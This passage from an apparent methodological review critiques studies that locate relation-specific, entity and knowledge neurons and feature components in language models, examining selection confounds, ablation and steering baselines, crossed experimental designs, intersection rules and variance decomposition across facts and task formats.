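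The effect could also come from the answers. There are only seven continents, so at least some of the 50 held-out landmarks must share answers with the selection set. A unit that promotes "Europe" could be among the top units for "continent" and affect held-out landmarks too. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer distinct answers depend on fewer critical units, which would explain why constellations and instruments are so sensitive. That pattern would also make sense if many of the critical units promoted particular answers.

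### The same words in selection and testing

The template is the fixed wording into which the experimenter inserts a subject. Every continent prompt in both the selection set and the test set contains "is on the continent of", so a unit that responds to the word "continent" could be mistaken for a relation unit in both sets.

A few relations have a second English wording. For "occupation", the prompts "Martin Burrell works as a?" and "By profession, Martin Burrell is a?" share no important words besides the name. The experiments on monkeys and patients used this kind of rewording. In this study, however, the researchers built both prompt sets from the same templates, so they did not test whether units selected with one wording also matter for another.

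Their experiment with other languages comes closer. They translated the held-out prompts into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, and zeroed the units they had selected with English prompts. Accuracy fell for most relations in nearly all the languages. One exception was "country" in the 13B model, where zeroing the units eliminated correct answers in English but not in German. A unit that merely detects the English word "father" is unlikely to explain a drop on "Der Vater von Ronald Reagan heißt". The results for Chinese and Japanese are harder to interpret because the models often did badly in those languages before ablation.

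The translations are good evidence that many of the units are more than word detectors. They don't rule out that a unit responds to the kind of subject rather than the relation, because the German prompts are about the same people and companies, and the answers are the same apart from the language. For example, a unit that responds to stars could affect constellation questions in all six languages.

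### Mothers and fathers

The overlap between the lists for different relations is another way to look for effects of the subjects. Two sets of 3,000 units drawn at random from the 7B model would share about 11 units, or somewhat more if both sets came mostly from the middle layers. The lists for "mother" and "father" shared 2,053 units, or 68%. Those for "occupation" and "playing position" shared 297, and most other pairs also shared far fewer than "mother" and "father".

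"Mother" and "father" are also the only two relations that share many subjects. Other pairs shared at most ten in the selection sets, and most shared none. Liu and colleagues accept that the shared subjects, mostly celebrities, may explain the large overlap between the two relations' top units. If so, many of the top units for "father" respond to something about the celebrities and would also have been top units for any other question about them.

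But these relations are also close in meaning, since both are about a parent. Apart from the person named, their prompts differ in only one word ("Ronald Reagan's father is named?" and "Demi Moore's mother is named?"), and the answer to both is a person's name. Any of these similarities could produce shared units, and we can't tell from the single figure of 2,053 how much each one contributes.

The researchers' choice of negative examples increases the overlap under all of these explanations. If the relations contribute equally, only one in eleven negative examples for "father" is about a mother. A unit that responds equally to both parents and to nothing else scores 0.73, so the ranking does little to favour units that distinguish them. A unit that responds to the celebrities in these two relations, but not to the other people in the dataset, gets the same score. Ablation also does little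 to distinguish the explanations. Zeroing the units for "father" reduced accuracy on mothers, but this was to be expected with so many units in common. Some test questions about mothers may also concern people whose fathers appeared in the selection set, because the researchers separated subjects only within each relation.

A follow-up study, *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), reports that the entanglement between relations is structural and not an artifact of subject overlap. Three of its four authors also worked on the original study. The finding makes closeness in meaning a more likely explanation for "mother" and "father", but doesn't establish it, since prompts for two relations with no subjects in common may still both be about celebrities and use almost the same words.

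### What a list of the top 3,000 can establish

A top-k ranking sorts the candidates by score and keeps the first k, so it always returns k units. With k = 3,000, the list would contain 2,960 other units if a relation had only 40 specific ones, and it would leave out most of the specific units if there were 40,000. The ranking would still return 3,000 units if the experimenter shuffled the labels so that "positive" meant nothing. Getting a list is therefore not evidence that relation-specific neurons exist, and the list's length doesn't measure how many there are.

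Liu and colleagues' lists changed little when they sampled different negative examples, so the ranking isn't mostly due to chance. They chose 3,000 units partly because performance on other relations stayed fairly stable up to somewhere between 3,000 and 10,000. That is a reasonable way to choose a single number for all relations, but the right number probably varies by relation, as Hirlimann and colleagues found. They also found that the results depend on which internal signal is used to identify the units.

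The ablation results apply to the list as a whole, so they don't show that every unit in it tracks the relation. Suppose 200 of the 3,000 units track the relation, 800 track the kind of subject, and the rest do nothing relevant. Zeroing the list would still reduce accuracy, and zeroing a random set would not. This would show that the list contains units the model needs for the task, but it would be a mistake to call all 3,000 relation neurons. Testing the units one at a time would not easily fix this, because the researchers' results suggest that the model can often do without a small group.

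The random sets are also a weak baseline. They come from all layers and include many units that may hardly respond to the prompts, whereas the selected units are mostly in the middle layers and have relatively high values on the relation being tested. A random set with the same distribution over layers and similar typical activations would be a fairer comparison. A set that responds equally strongly to the same kind of subject when the question is different would be better still. To check the scores, the experimenter could shuffle the labels many times and keep only units that score higher than the best ones under shuffling. This would remove the need to fix k in advance, although a star detector would still pass.

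The follow-up contains another case in which the choice of entities seems to matter. The original method found no strong set of units for the maker of a product. Hirlimann and colleagues attribute this to the variety within the category, and report that ablation had a substantially stronger effect when they targeted only the makers of cars. This restriction narrows the range of subjects but keeps the same relation between product and company. The units could depend on the pairing of an operation with a kind of entity, in this case finding the maker of a car, or they could be units for cars. Either way, the result doesn't fit well with a single set of units that handles "maker of" for every product.

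Work on larger components raises a similar doubt about whether the relations in a dataset match the distinctions a model makes. A linear relation decoder uses a matrix W and a constant vector b to map an entity's vector s to Ws + b, which approximates the answer's vector. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each decoder to the subjects of every other relation. They found that the decoders extract broad properties, such as a general "country of" property that covers both the country of a capital city and the country of a food. The decoders are linear maps fitted to a model's internal vectors, so the result doesn't show that single neurons work this way, but it suggests another possibility, that relation neurons track the kind of answer.

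### Asking several questions about the same people

Asking about several relations for the same people would show whether a neuron is selective for the relation or for the entities. The experiment would use people whose father, mother, occupation and place of birth the model can correctly give, and would ask all four questions about each person. In this crossed design, a neuron that responds only to celebrities, or only to athletes, has the same average response to all four questions, so it no longer looks specific to any one relation.

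The scores for "father" show what this would change. The figures for the nested design again assume that all 12 relations contribute equally:

| Unit responds to | Nested design | Crossed design with four relations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| All people | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Only the celebrities in the two parent relations | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Questions about either parent | 0.73 | 0.50 |
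| Questions about fathers only | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The nested design gives a celebrity unit and a parent unit the same score, so it can't distinguish the two explanations for the shared units. In the crossed design, only the celebrity unit's score falls to chance. If the lists for "mother" and "father" still had most of their units in common with that design, shared subjects could not be the reason.

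The test questions should be about new people, as in the original experiment. After zeroing the units for "father", one would ask all four questions about these people. A drop on the father question alone would point to the relation, or at least to something that distinguishes it from the other three questions. A drop on all four would suggest that the units help the model recognise the person.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) is a partial precedent. It uses several relations for each category of entity, such as birthplace and occupation for people. It trains a separate linear probe (a simple classifier or predictor) for each relation and tests it on subjects that were not in the training data. This shows that the necessary facts can be assembled, but it doesn't identify relation neurons, because the probes take whole vectors as input.

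Asking about every relation for every person would still leave the relation confounded with the wording and the kind of answer. Each question therefore also needs a second wording, such as "Ronald Reagan is the son of a man named" for "father". To separate the relation from the kind of answer, one could ask for both country of birth and country of death. A unit that tracks countries as a kind of answer should respond to both questions, whereas a unit for country of birth should respond to only one. It would help to choose many people who died outside their country of birth, since otherwise a unit for a particular country would also respond to both questions.

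## Entity neurons found by varying the question about one entity

Asking several questions about the same person can also reveal neurons that respond to that person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven open models for such neurons, which they call entity cells. (The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one familiar person.) They kept the entity fixed and varied the operation, the reverse of the search for relation-specific neurons. Their evidence is fairly strong in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and much weaker in models from other families.

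### Scoring neurons for a steady response

The 200 entities come from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places, films and other subjects. Yona and colleagues put each name into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump", replacing "origin" with other attributes such as "role" or "location". They recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name, after the model had processed the attribute.

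Neurons differ widely in their typical activations, so the researchers also ran 399 generic prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and computed each neuron's mean and standard deviation over them. A neuron's standardised activation, z, is the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds that mean. The stability score of a neuron for an entity is

score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

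where the mean and standard deviation are over the prompts about the entity, and ε, one millionth, prevents division by zero. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate for that entity.

Suppose four neurons have these standardised activations on prompts about Barack Obama:

| Neuron | origin | role | location | age | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and steady | 9 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
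| Strong but dependent on the question | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weak and steady | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Strongly negative and steady | −9 | −11 | −9 | −11 | −10 | 1 | 100 |

The first two neurons have the same mean, but the second scores a tenth as high because it varies with the question. Squaring the mean keeps the negative neuron's sign from lowering its score, which makes sense for gated neurons. The weak neuron is more of a problem, since it hardly responds to Obama and still scores higher than the second.

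Using few prompts makes this problem worse. The template list contains 100 attributes, but Yona and colleagues report using two prompts per entity and acknowledge that this can make the results for individual entities unstable. With two prompts, the standard deviation is half the difference between the two values. A neuron with values of 2.00 and 2.01 scores about 804, while one with values of 10 and 12 scores 121. Among the model's roughly half a million neurons, some will have two nearly equal values by chance.

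### No comparison with other entities

In the table of operations and entities, the score uses one column at a time. The mean of the column for entity e is m + β(e), and the variation within the column comes from the operation effect and the interaction. A high score therefore means that the question makes little difference for this entity. It doesn't show whether the high mean comes from the entity effect β(e) or from m, which is the same for all entities. A neuron that responded equally to every name could score 100 for all 200 names.

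Standardising doesn't solve this, because the researchers recorded the generic activations at the last token of each prompt. In the Eiffel Tower prompt that token is "in", so a neuron active on names in general would stand out from the baseline.

The results make it less likely that these neurons are general name detectors. Yona and colleagues list the top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B for every entity, and the list contains 197 different neurons. If a few neurons responded strongly and steadily to all names, they should have appeared repeatedly. But accidental near-ties could also produce a different top neuron for each entity, so the list alone doesn't establish selectivity.

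Three pairs of entities in the list share a neuron: Troy and Helen of Troy, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, but so do Mexico and New Mexico, which have different neurons. This may be because some of these neurons depend on roughly the last two words of the prompt. The templates put "of" before the name, so the prompts for Troy and Helen of Troy both end in "of Troy", whereas those for Mexico and New Mexico end in "of Mexico" and "New Mexico". Four pairs are too few to be confident about this.

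If every entity gets the same questions, the design is crossed and the experimenter can estimate β(e) directly. Yona and colleagues instead used interventions to compare entities.

### Reversing a neuron's contribution

In the first intervention, they multiplied a neuron's activation by a factor they lowered from 1 to −3. They measured how well the model recalled facts about an entity, on a scale where 1 is its normal performance. When they applied a factor of −3 to the top neuron for Obama, which is in layer 2, recall about Obama fell to 0.123. Recall about Donald Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996.

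Multiplying the neuron's activation adds a comparison between entities, which the score lacks. If the activation is 5 on prompts about Obama and 0.1 on prompts about Trump, multiplying by −3 gives −15 and −0.3, so the change is 50 times larger for Obama. If the neuron were equally active for both, its activation would change by the same amount for both, and recall about Trump would probably suffer too.

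But a factor of −3 makes the model subtract three times what the neuron normally adds, rather than just removing the neuron's contribution. This could disrupt recall even if the model didn't need the neuron. Yona and colleagues describe the result as evidence of necessity, but setting the activation to zero or its mean would test that better.

Across the 200 entities, 131 of the top neurons passed a filter based on this intervention. To pass, a neuron had to substantially reduce recall of the target entity under the intervention without causing the model to break down generally. None of the 16 top neurons in layer 0 passed, perhaps because neurons in such an early layer respond to little more than a single token.

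A neuron can pass the filter and still respond to more than one entity. One neuron passed for both the city of Madrid and the club Atlético de Madrid. Whether a neuron passes depends on which entities serve as controls. Trump is an easy control for Obama, while Michelle Obama would be a harder one because her name ends in the same word and she is associated with many of the same facts.

### Activating a neuron without the name

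The second intervention tests whether activating the neuron is enough for the model to recall facts about the entity. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's state at X to an average over entities. They then set the entity's neuron to a value based on its activation in prompts that contain the name. They counted the model as correct if the first token of the right answer was among its five most likely next tokens.

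They used neurons that had passed the filter and the 109 questions that the model got right when it saw the name:

| State at X | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Average over entities | 1.8% |
| Average, plus another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| Average, plus the right neuron | 63.3% |

The control in the second row shows that activating just any entity's neuron isn't enough. Using a single neuron worked for 41 of 79 entities, and using several worked for 42.

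The 63.3% figure is probably optimistic. For each entity, the researchers tried nine strengths, up to 200 times the neuron's usual departure from the average, and kept the one that worked best. They acknowledge that this can inflate the result. It would also inflate the difference from the control, unless they chose the best of nine strengths for the other entities' neurons too.

Distinguishing entities from operations also depends on the number of questions per entity. The test had 109 questions about 79 entities, with at most two per entity, so 49 entities had only one. If activating Obama's neuron produces "Michelle" in response to the question about his spouse, the neuron might represent Obama or simply promote "Michelle". A second question, such as where he was born, would help distinguish these possibilities. The researchers selected the neurons with different prompts, though, so it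 would be somewhat of a coincidence if many of them promoted just the answer that the test required.

A neuron that is enough to bring out a fact does not necessarily store it. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied whole layer states at the entity's tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. To find which layers a fact requires, they replaced the states of the other layers with states from a prompt about a different entity, such as Bill Gates instead of Angela Merkel. Most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them, and most also had an alternative set of layers that was sufficient. This is compatible with the injection results, since the layers after the injected neuron still run normally and could complete the retrieval.

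### Why the top neurons are in early layers

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28 layers. The two exceptions were the neurons for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also common words. Yona and colleagues argue that their method did not impose this pattern, because they ranked the neurons of all layers together.

However, the score itself may favour early layers, though this is an inference from the formula that the researchers didn't test. Attention gradually mixes the question into the state at the name's last token, so in the first few layers that state may contain little of the question. Neurons there would then vary little between questions, whatever they respond to. If a neuron received only the current token, its standard deviation across questions would be 0, and a standardised activation of 1 would give it a score of a million. A later neuron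 that responded strongly to Obama and slightly to the question would rank far below it.

The score is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in models from other families it typically selected neurons from a broader and deeper range of layers. Other research also suggests that models put names together early. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that twelve models join words they receive in pieces mainly in the first 6–30% of layers. Layers 0 to 5 are the first 21% of Qwen2.5-7B. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that found neurons for "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian". Some of the top neurons may similarly join the pieces of names, which would also fit a neuron that responds to "of Troy".

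Invented names would be a useful check. If the top neurons for these names were also in layers 0 to 5, the pattern would probably have more to do with the score, or with how models process names in general, than with knowledge of particular entities.

### Misspellings, acronyms and other languages

A neuron that responds steadily to questions about Obama may be responding only to the token "Obama". Changing the question can't reveal this, because every prompt contains the same name. Yona and colleagues therefore repeated the search with other forms of the name, which serve the same purpose as the second cue for each rule in the experiments on monkeys.

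Most variants of the spelling and phrasing of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. Some of these variants are stricter tests than others. If a misspelling affects only the first name, the last token is still "Obama", so a neuron that detects only that token would pass. A response to one token can't easily explain the "FBI" and "Paris" results, because an acronym looks completely different from its full form, as do versions of "Paris" in different scripts. However, this evidence covers only three entities.

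An entity neuron should also distinguish different entities that have the same name. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, call this problem ambiguity and separate it from variability, where one entity has several names. They studied both by clustering the internal representations of five models, so their findings don't concern single neurons. Yona and colleagues tested variants of a name but not shared names, although their list contains many ambiguous names, such as Georgia, which is both a country and a US state. One could compare the Georgia neuron's activation at the last token of "Atlanta, the capital of Georgia" and "Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia". The neuron is in layer 1 and may well respond equally to both, in which case it would be a neuron for the name. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, which suggests that some of the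 neurons respond to names rather than entities.

### Weaker results in other models

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the original for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the filter. This suggests that the neurons persist through further training, but it isn't an independent replication, because one model is derived from the other. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, the top neurons were again mostly in early layers, but the interventions had weaker effects. The comparison of Obama with Trump was noisy in this model, so the researchers also compared London with Paris, which separated more cleanly.

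The results were worse in the other four families:

| Model | Neurons that passed the filter | Of these, successful injections | Same neuron for other forms of a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, 131 neurons passed the filter, and injection succeeded for 75 of them. In Llama and Mistral, both tests succeeded for only 5 of the 200 entities. Injection worked better in OLMo, but suppressing a neuron there also affected the control entity.

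Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may be responsible. The other models may instead spread an entity over several neurons, which a score for single neurons could miss. Either way, the results for Qwen2.5-7B are weak evidence for single-neuron access to entities in other models.

### Knowledge neurons and paraphrases of one fact

Earlier work on facts kept both the entity and the question fixed. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that express a particular fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They examined neurons in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, at the blank where the answer belongs. To measure a neuron's contribution, they raised its activation in steps from 0 to its actual value and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They did this for about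 nine wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that contributed strongly under most of them, which left about four neurons per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average.

The paraphrases were meant to remove neurons that respond to syntax or particular words. But all the paraphrases of a fact have the same operation, entity and answer, so the neurons that remain could depend on any of these or on their combination. Neurons P, Q and R from the first example all have an activation of 4 on the question about the capital of France, and rewording that question would not distinguish them.

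Dai and colleagues also found that two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two with different relations shared only 0.09. Some of the neurons therefore seem to be associated with the relation, or with the kind of answer it calls for. To find out how many are associated with the entity, one would need to compare facts about the same entity, such as Ireland's capital and its continent.

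The researchers also measured the neurons' activations on web texts. The average was 0.485 when a text mentioned both the entity and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 when it mentioned only the entity, with a random word blanked out. This is evidence that the neurons don't simply respond to the entity, but the model was no longer predicting the same answer in the second case. The researchers' example sentences are more informative about the operation. The neurons for Ireland's capital averaged 5.77 on a sentence calling Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, and 1.27 on one calling it an iconic destination. Both sentences contain Ireland and have Dublin as the answer, so the difference suggests that the relation matters, although the researchers picked these sentences from the two ends of the ranking.

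In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) later found that different wordings of a fact often lead to different neurons. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons found for 77% of facts overlapped little between wordings under all three methods they tried. For such facts, erasing the neurons found with one wording had almost no effect on the answers to other wordings. Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons belong to the query, not the fact. A method that keeps only the neurons shared by most wordings would discard many of these neurons.

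Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, question whether the neurons represent facts. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to BERT's grammatical choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those". The method picked out one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones, much as it had picked out a few neurons for each fact. Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of other plural words such as "several", but also of "scattered", which isn't plural but tends to occur with plural nouns. The neuron's effect seems to depend more on which words occur together than on the grammatical rule.

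Suppression also changed probabilities much more than decisions. In Niu and colleagues' grammar tests on BERT, accuracy fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. They conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. The small drop is weak support for this, since other parts of the model may compensate for a neuron that does represent a fact. The result for "scattered" is stronger support because it shows that the method can select a neuron that promotes a group of words. A neuron for Ireland's capital might likewise promote "Dublin" and words that often appear near it.

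In a small test on the last layer of GPT-2 Small, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) found eight neurons with an even more general response, each ranking among the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 different prompts. Selecting neurons with paraphrases of one fact can't exclude a neuron that contributes to nearly every fact, just as selecting them with several questions about Obama can't exclude one that responds to every name. To exclude either kind, the experimenter has to include other entities in the selection.

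## Complete grids of facts and questions

A complete crossed design can exclude neurons that respond to every entity or to every question. Two studies of language models used such a design and reached different conclusions. In one, the model seems to combine some parts for a country with other parts for a question about it. In the other, the model seems to use different parts for each way of asking about the same fact. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers selected the parts.

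### Countries, words and verbs

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built three complete tables for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google:

| Entities | Operations |
|---|---|
| 10 countries | capital, currency, main language |
| 11 English words | translate into Spanish, French, German |
| 8 English verbs | synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form, first letter |

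The model answered all of these questions correctly, so the tables have no gaps.

The units are features from sparse autoencoders, not neurons. At each layer, the autoencoder represents the residual-stream vector as 16,384 features, nearly all of them zero at any given token, and can approximately reconstruct the vector from them. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons because each one is rarely active. But the residual stream contains the output of all earlier layers, including attention, so one feature can reflect the output of many neurons.

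For each prompt, the researchers took the five most active features at every token in every layer. They linked features in adjacent layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt, and dropped features that were active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. The remaining features formed separate linked groups, which they call components. Setting a component to zero usually changed the model's predictions little, but two or three components per prompt had a much larger effect. From these, the researchers chose the ones that seemed to represent the country or the question. Setting the China component to zero, for example, changed the model's top predictions for China's capital from Beijing to Madrid, Warsaw and Rome.

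They then applied an intersection rule. The final China component contains only the features shared by the China components from the capital, currency and language prompts. The final "capital" component contains only the features shared by the capital components for all ten countries. They did the same for translation. For verbs, they kept a separate component for each pairing of verb and operation, because this worked better in the next experiment.

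In that experiment, called steering, the researchers set the component for something in the prompt to zero and amplified another. For example, if the prompt asks for China's language, zeroing the China component and amplifying the Nigeria component should make the model answer "English". The steering prompts were worded differently from those used for selection.

| Table | Success when changing the entity | Changing the operation | Changing both |
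|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

In the tests on countries, the researchers could change the country and keep the question, or change the question and keep the country. Changing both worked about as often as expected if the two changes succeeded independently (0.96 × 0.93 = 0.89). A model with largely separate parts for entities and operations would produce this result.

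The verb averages combine very different success rates. Steering towards "first letter" worked 81% of the time and towards "capitalise" 31%, but steering towards synonym, antonym or past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer, may capture these operations better.

All of these rates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the amplification strength that gave the highest success rate. Doubling the best strength for countries reduced success from 96% to 54%. Also, three of the countries use the euro and three have English as the listed language, so 12 of the 270 possible changes of country don't change the right answer.

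The country results held up in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%. Steering with only the most influential feature for each country and question gave 83%, 83% and 75%, so one feature produces much of the effect, though whole components work better. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate what the MLP computes. In a small trial, steering translations with them succeeded only about 27% of the time, which is less encouraging for finding the same thing in neurons.

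The components also differed in depth. Eight of the ten country components, and all those for words and verbs, began in the first layer. Most components for country questions and target languages were confined to the last quarter to half of the network. This agrees with the early entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, but the prompts may have contributed to the difference. Each selection prompt began with three solved examples, such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima." The country being asked about appeared only once, while the words "capital city" appeared four times and the answers Lima, Seoul and Riyadh also showed that the question was about capitals. Zeroing an early component that responds to the word "capital" might therefore have changed little, in which case the researchers would not have selected it. They didn't test this, though they could have by using prompts without examples.

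### What an intersection throws away

The example neurons P, Q and R show what the rule does. Add a neuron S with an activation of 4 on all four prompts, and count a neuron as active if it exceeds 2:

| Neuron | Active on | In the list for France? | In the list for "capital"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | both capital prompts | no | yes |
| Q | both France prompts | yes | no |
| R | capital of France only | no | no |
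| S | all four prompts | yes | yes |

R is missing from both lists, however strongly it responds and however much the model depends on it. Intersecting discards pair-specific units by construction, so finding a France list and a "capital" list doesn't show how many units like R there are. S has the opposite problem and appears in both. Deng and colleagues' 1% filter removes features that are active nearly everywhere, but a feature for countries in general could pass it.

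For countries, the intersection rule seems to have removed little from the chosen components. The main China components from the capital and currency prompts were identical, and the language components from the China and Nigeria prompts were almost the same. For verbs, pair-specific components performed better, which suggests that an intersection would have removed something useful.

An intersection also gets stricter as the table grows. Suppose chance variation makes a unit miss the cutoff on 10% of the prompts where it should be active. The unit stays in an intersection over three prompts 73% of the time, but in one over ten prompts only 35% of the time. The country components had to be consistent across three questions and the question components across ten countries, so the criterion was stricter for the question components.

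An intersection keeps only units that pass a cutoff on every prompt, so it can select different units than averaging would. A unit with values of 5, 5, 5 and 0.4 on four prompts has a mean of 3.85 but fails a cutoff of 0.5, while a unit with a constant 0.6 passes. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) describes intersection as a way of averaging over whatever varies, and uses it to look for units in two code models that respond to programming constructs, such as a "for" loop. The results depended heavily on the cutoff. At 0.001 nearly every unit passed, at 0.1 almost none distinguished a construct from its keyword, and clear differences appeared only at 0.5. Every unit that passed did so on all the variations of a prompt. Wilam takes this as a sign of stable concept detectors, but units with large values on almost any code would also pass on every variation. A second set of prompts has the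 keyword in a comment, a string or a variable name. Subtracting the units active on those prompts removes units that are active on almost any code, as well as those that merely detect the keyword.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches on MLP neurons in their study of emotion in speech models. One of their rules ranks each neuron by its weakest score in any of eight languages. This works much like an intersection, and one poor estimate in one language is enough to eliminate a neuron. Another rule pools the languages before scoring, which comes close to estimating the main effect of emotion. When the researchers amplified the selected neurons, the weakest-language rule had the least selective effect of their three multilingual rules in all four models. When they switched the neurons off, it had the least selective effect in three of the four, and in one model it did not selectively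 impair the target emotion.

Lists of selected neurons can overlap little even when much of the underlying structure is shared. When Zhao and colleagues selected neurons separately in each language, the overlap between lists was mostly below 0.10 (1 means identical lists), although in one model the underlying scores correlated at up to about 0.6 between languages. A small overlap between lists is therefore weak evidence that the responses themselves are pair-specific.

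### The same fact in several formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, crossed 230 facts, 46 from each of five relations, with different task formats, each with ten wordings. A whole fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, takes the place of the entity. The operation is what the model must do with the fact: complete a sentence, fill in a blank, answer an open question, pick the right option, pick the wrong option, or judge a statement true or false.

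The extra wordings are paraphrase replicates. With one prompt per cell, an interaction between fact and format can't be distinguished from an effect of the particular wording. The variation among ten prompts in a cell gives an estimate of the noise.

This first analysis concerns the model's answers, not its activations. For OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the researchers took the log-probability of the right answer, adjusted for the chance of guessing it. They divided its variance into a part for the fact, a part for the format, their interaction, and the variation between wordings:

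| Stage of training | Format | Fact | Interaction | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 84% | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| End of main pretraining | 60% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Final model | 3% | 35% | 23% | 39% |

If all formats drew on one store of facts, and each format only made every fact easier or harder by the same amount, fact and format would not interact. Elhelo and colleagues rejected this hypothesis at every checkpoint. A separate analysis of learning order supports the same conclusion. In 48% of the 1,031 testable cases, a fact the model already knew in one format had not appeared in another by the expected time.

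The interaction's 23% includes some noise. The final model's table has 230 facts in five formats, because the researchers dropped sentence completion for chat-trained models. The interaction therefore has 229 × 4 = 916 independent values, and the wordings have 230 × 5 × 9 = 10,350. If the noise is independent across prompts, it accounts for about 39% × 916 / 10,350 = 3.5 percentage points of the interaction's share, which leaves a little under 20%.

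The grouping of facts by relation could matter more. The analysis treats the 230 facts as a single factor, so any effect of format that differs between relations counts as an interaction between fact and format. If questions about musical instruments are unusually hard in multiple-choice form, for example, all 46 of those facts add to the interaction, even though the difficulty doesn't depend on the individual fact. The same would happen if the wordings for one relation and format were worse than the others. Splitting the interaction into relation × format and a remainder within each relation would show how much of it depends on individual facts.

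The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Without the adjustment for guessing, it was 41% in the final model. A ceiling effect can create an interaction even with a single store, because a well-known fact stays close to certain in every format, while a less familiar one can become less certain when the format is hard.

### Masks trained to single out one cell

To look inside the model, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask for each combination of fact and format in several OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models. A mask is a list of MLP neurons and attention heads. An optimiser adjusted the list to satisfy four requirements at once:

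| Requirement | What training rewards |
|---|---|
| Necessity | zeroing the listed units reduces the right answer to chance |
| Sufficiency | if a placeholder such as "xx" replaces the name, restoring only the listed units' original activations brings the answer back |
| Specificity | neither intervention affects other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats |
| Sparsity | the list is short |

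The specificity requirement must cover both the row and the column of the target cell. Zeroing a neuron like P damages a whole row, which a test with other formats alone would miss, and zeroing one like Q damages a whole column, which a test with other facts alone would miss. Only damage confined to one cell passes both tests. Deng and colleagues checked for side effects and found that zeroing country components left accuracy on the other country questions at 100%, but they report averages over a whole table, not separate figures for rows and columns.

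Elhelo and colleagues present the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B as a representative case. Zeroing a mask reduced accuracy on its own cell by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the mask's activations recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. Results were similar in Gemma-2-27B, where accuracy dropped by 10% to 93% on the target and by at most 2% elsewhere.

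The training objective rewards exactly this pattern, and with hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, a search might find a suitable list in any large network. The researchers therefore tested each mask on two wordings not used in its training and on a held-out quarter of the other facts. The results above come from these tests, so the masks are not just fitted to particular prompts. The search could also have failed, unlike a top-k ranking, which always returns k units. The held-out tests are good evidence that sets of units this specific exist.

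They can't show how much of the model's recall depends on such sets. The objective penalises any unit that serves several cells, so the optimiser avoids shared units even if the model relies on them heavily. The intersection rule does the opposite, keeping shared units and discarding pair-specific ones.

This affects how to interpret the small overlap between masks. At first, the researchers did not allow two masks for the same fact to share units. When they dropped this rule, the neurons in masks for different formats overlapped by about 0.05, against 0.004 for random sets from the same layers. The overlap is small, but more than ten times chance. A more informative comparison would be between two masks for the *same* fact and format. If an open question about France's capital had two entirely separate masks, finding separate masks for two formats would be weak evidence of a difference between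 the formats. Elhelo and colleagues propose searching for such masks in future work. They also found that ablation did less damage when the model reasoned step by step before answering, which suggests that the model could still retrieve the fact in another way.

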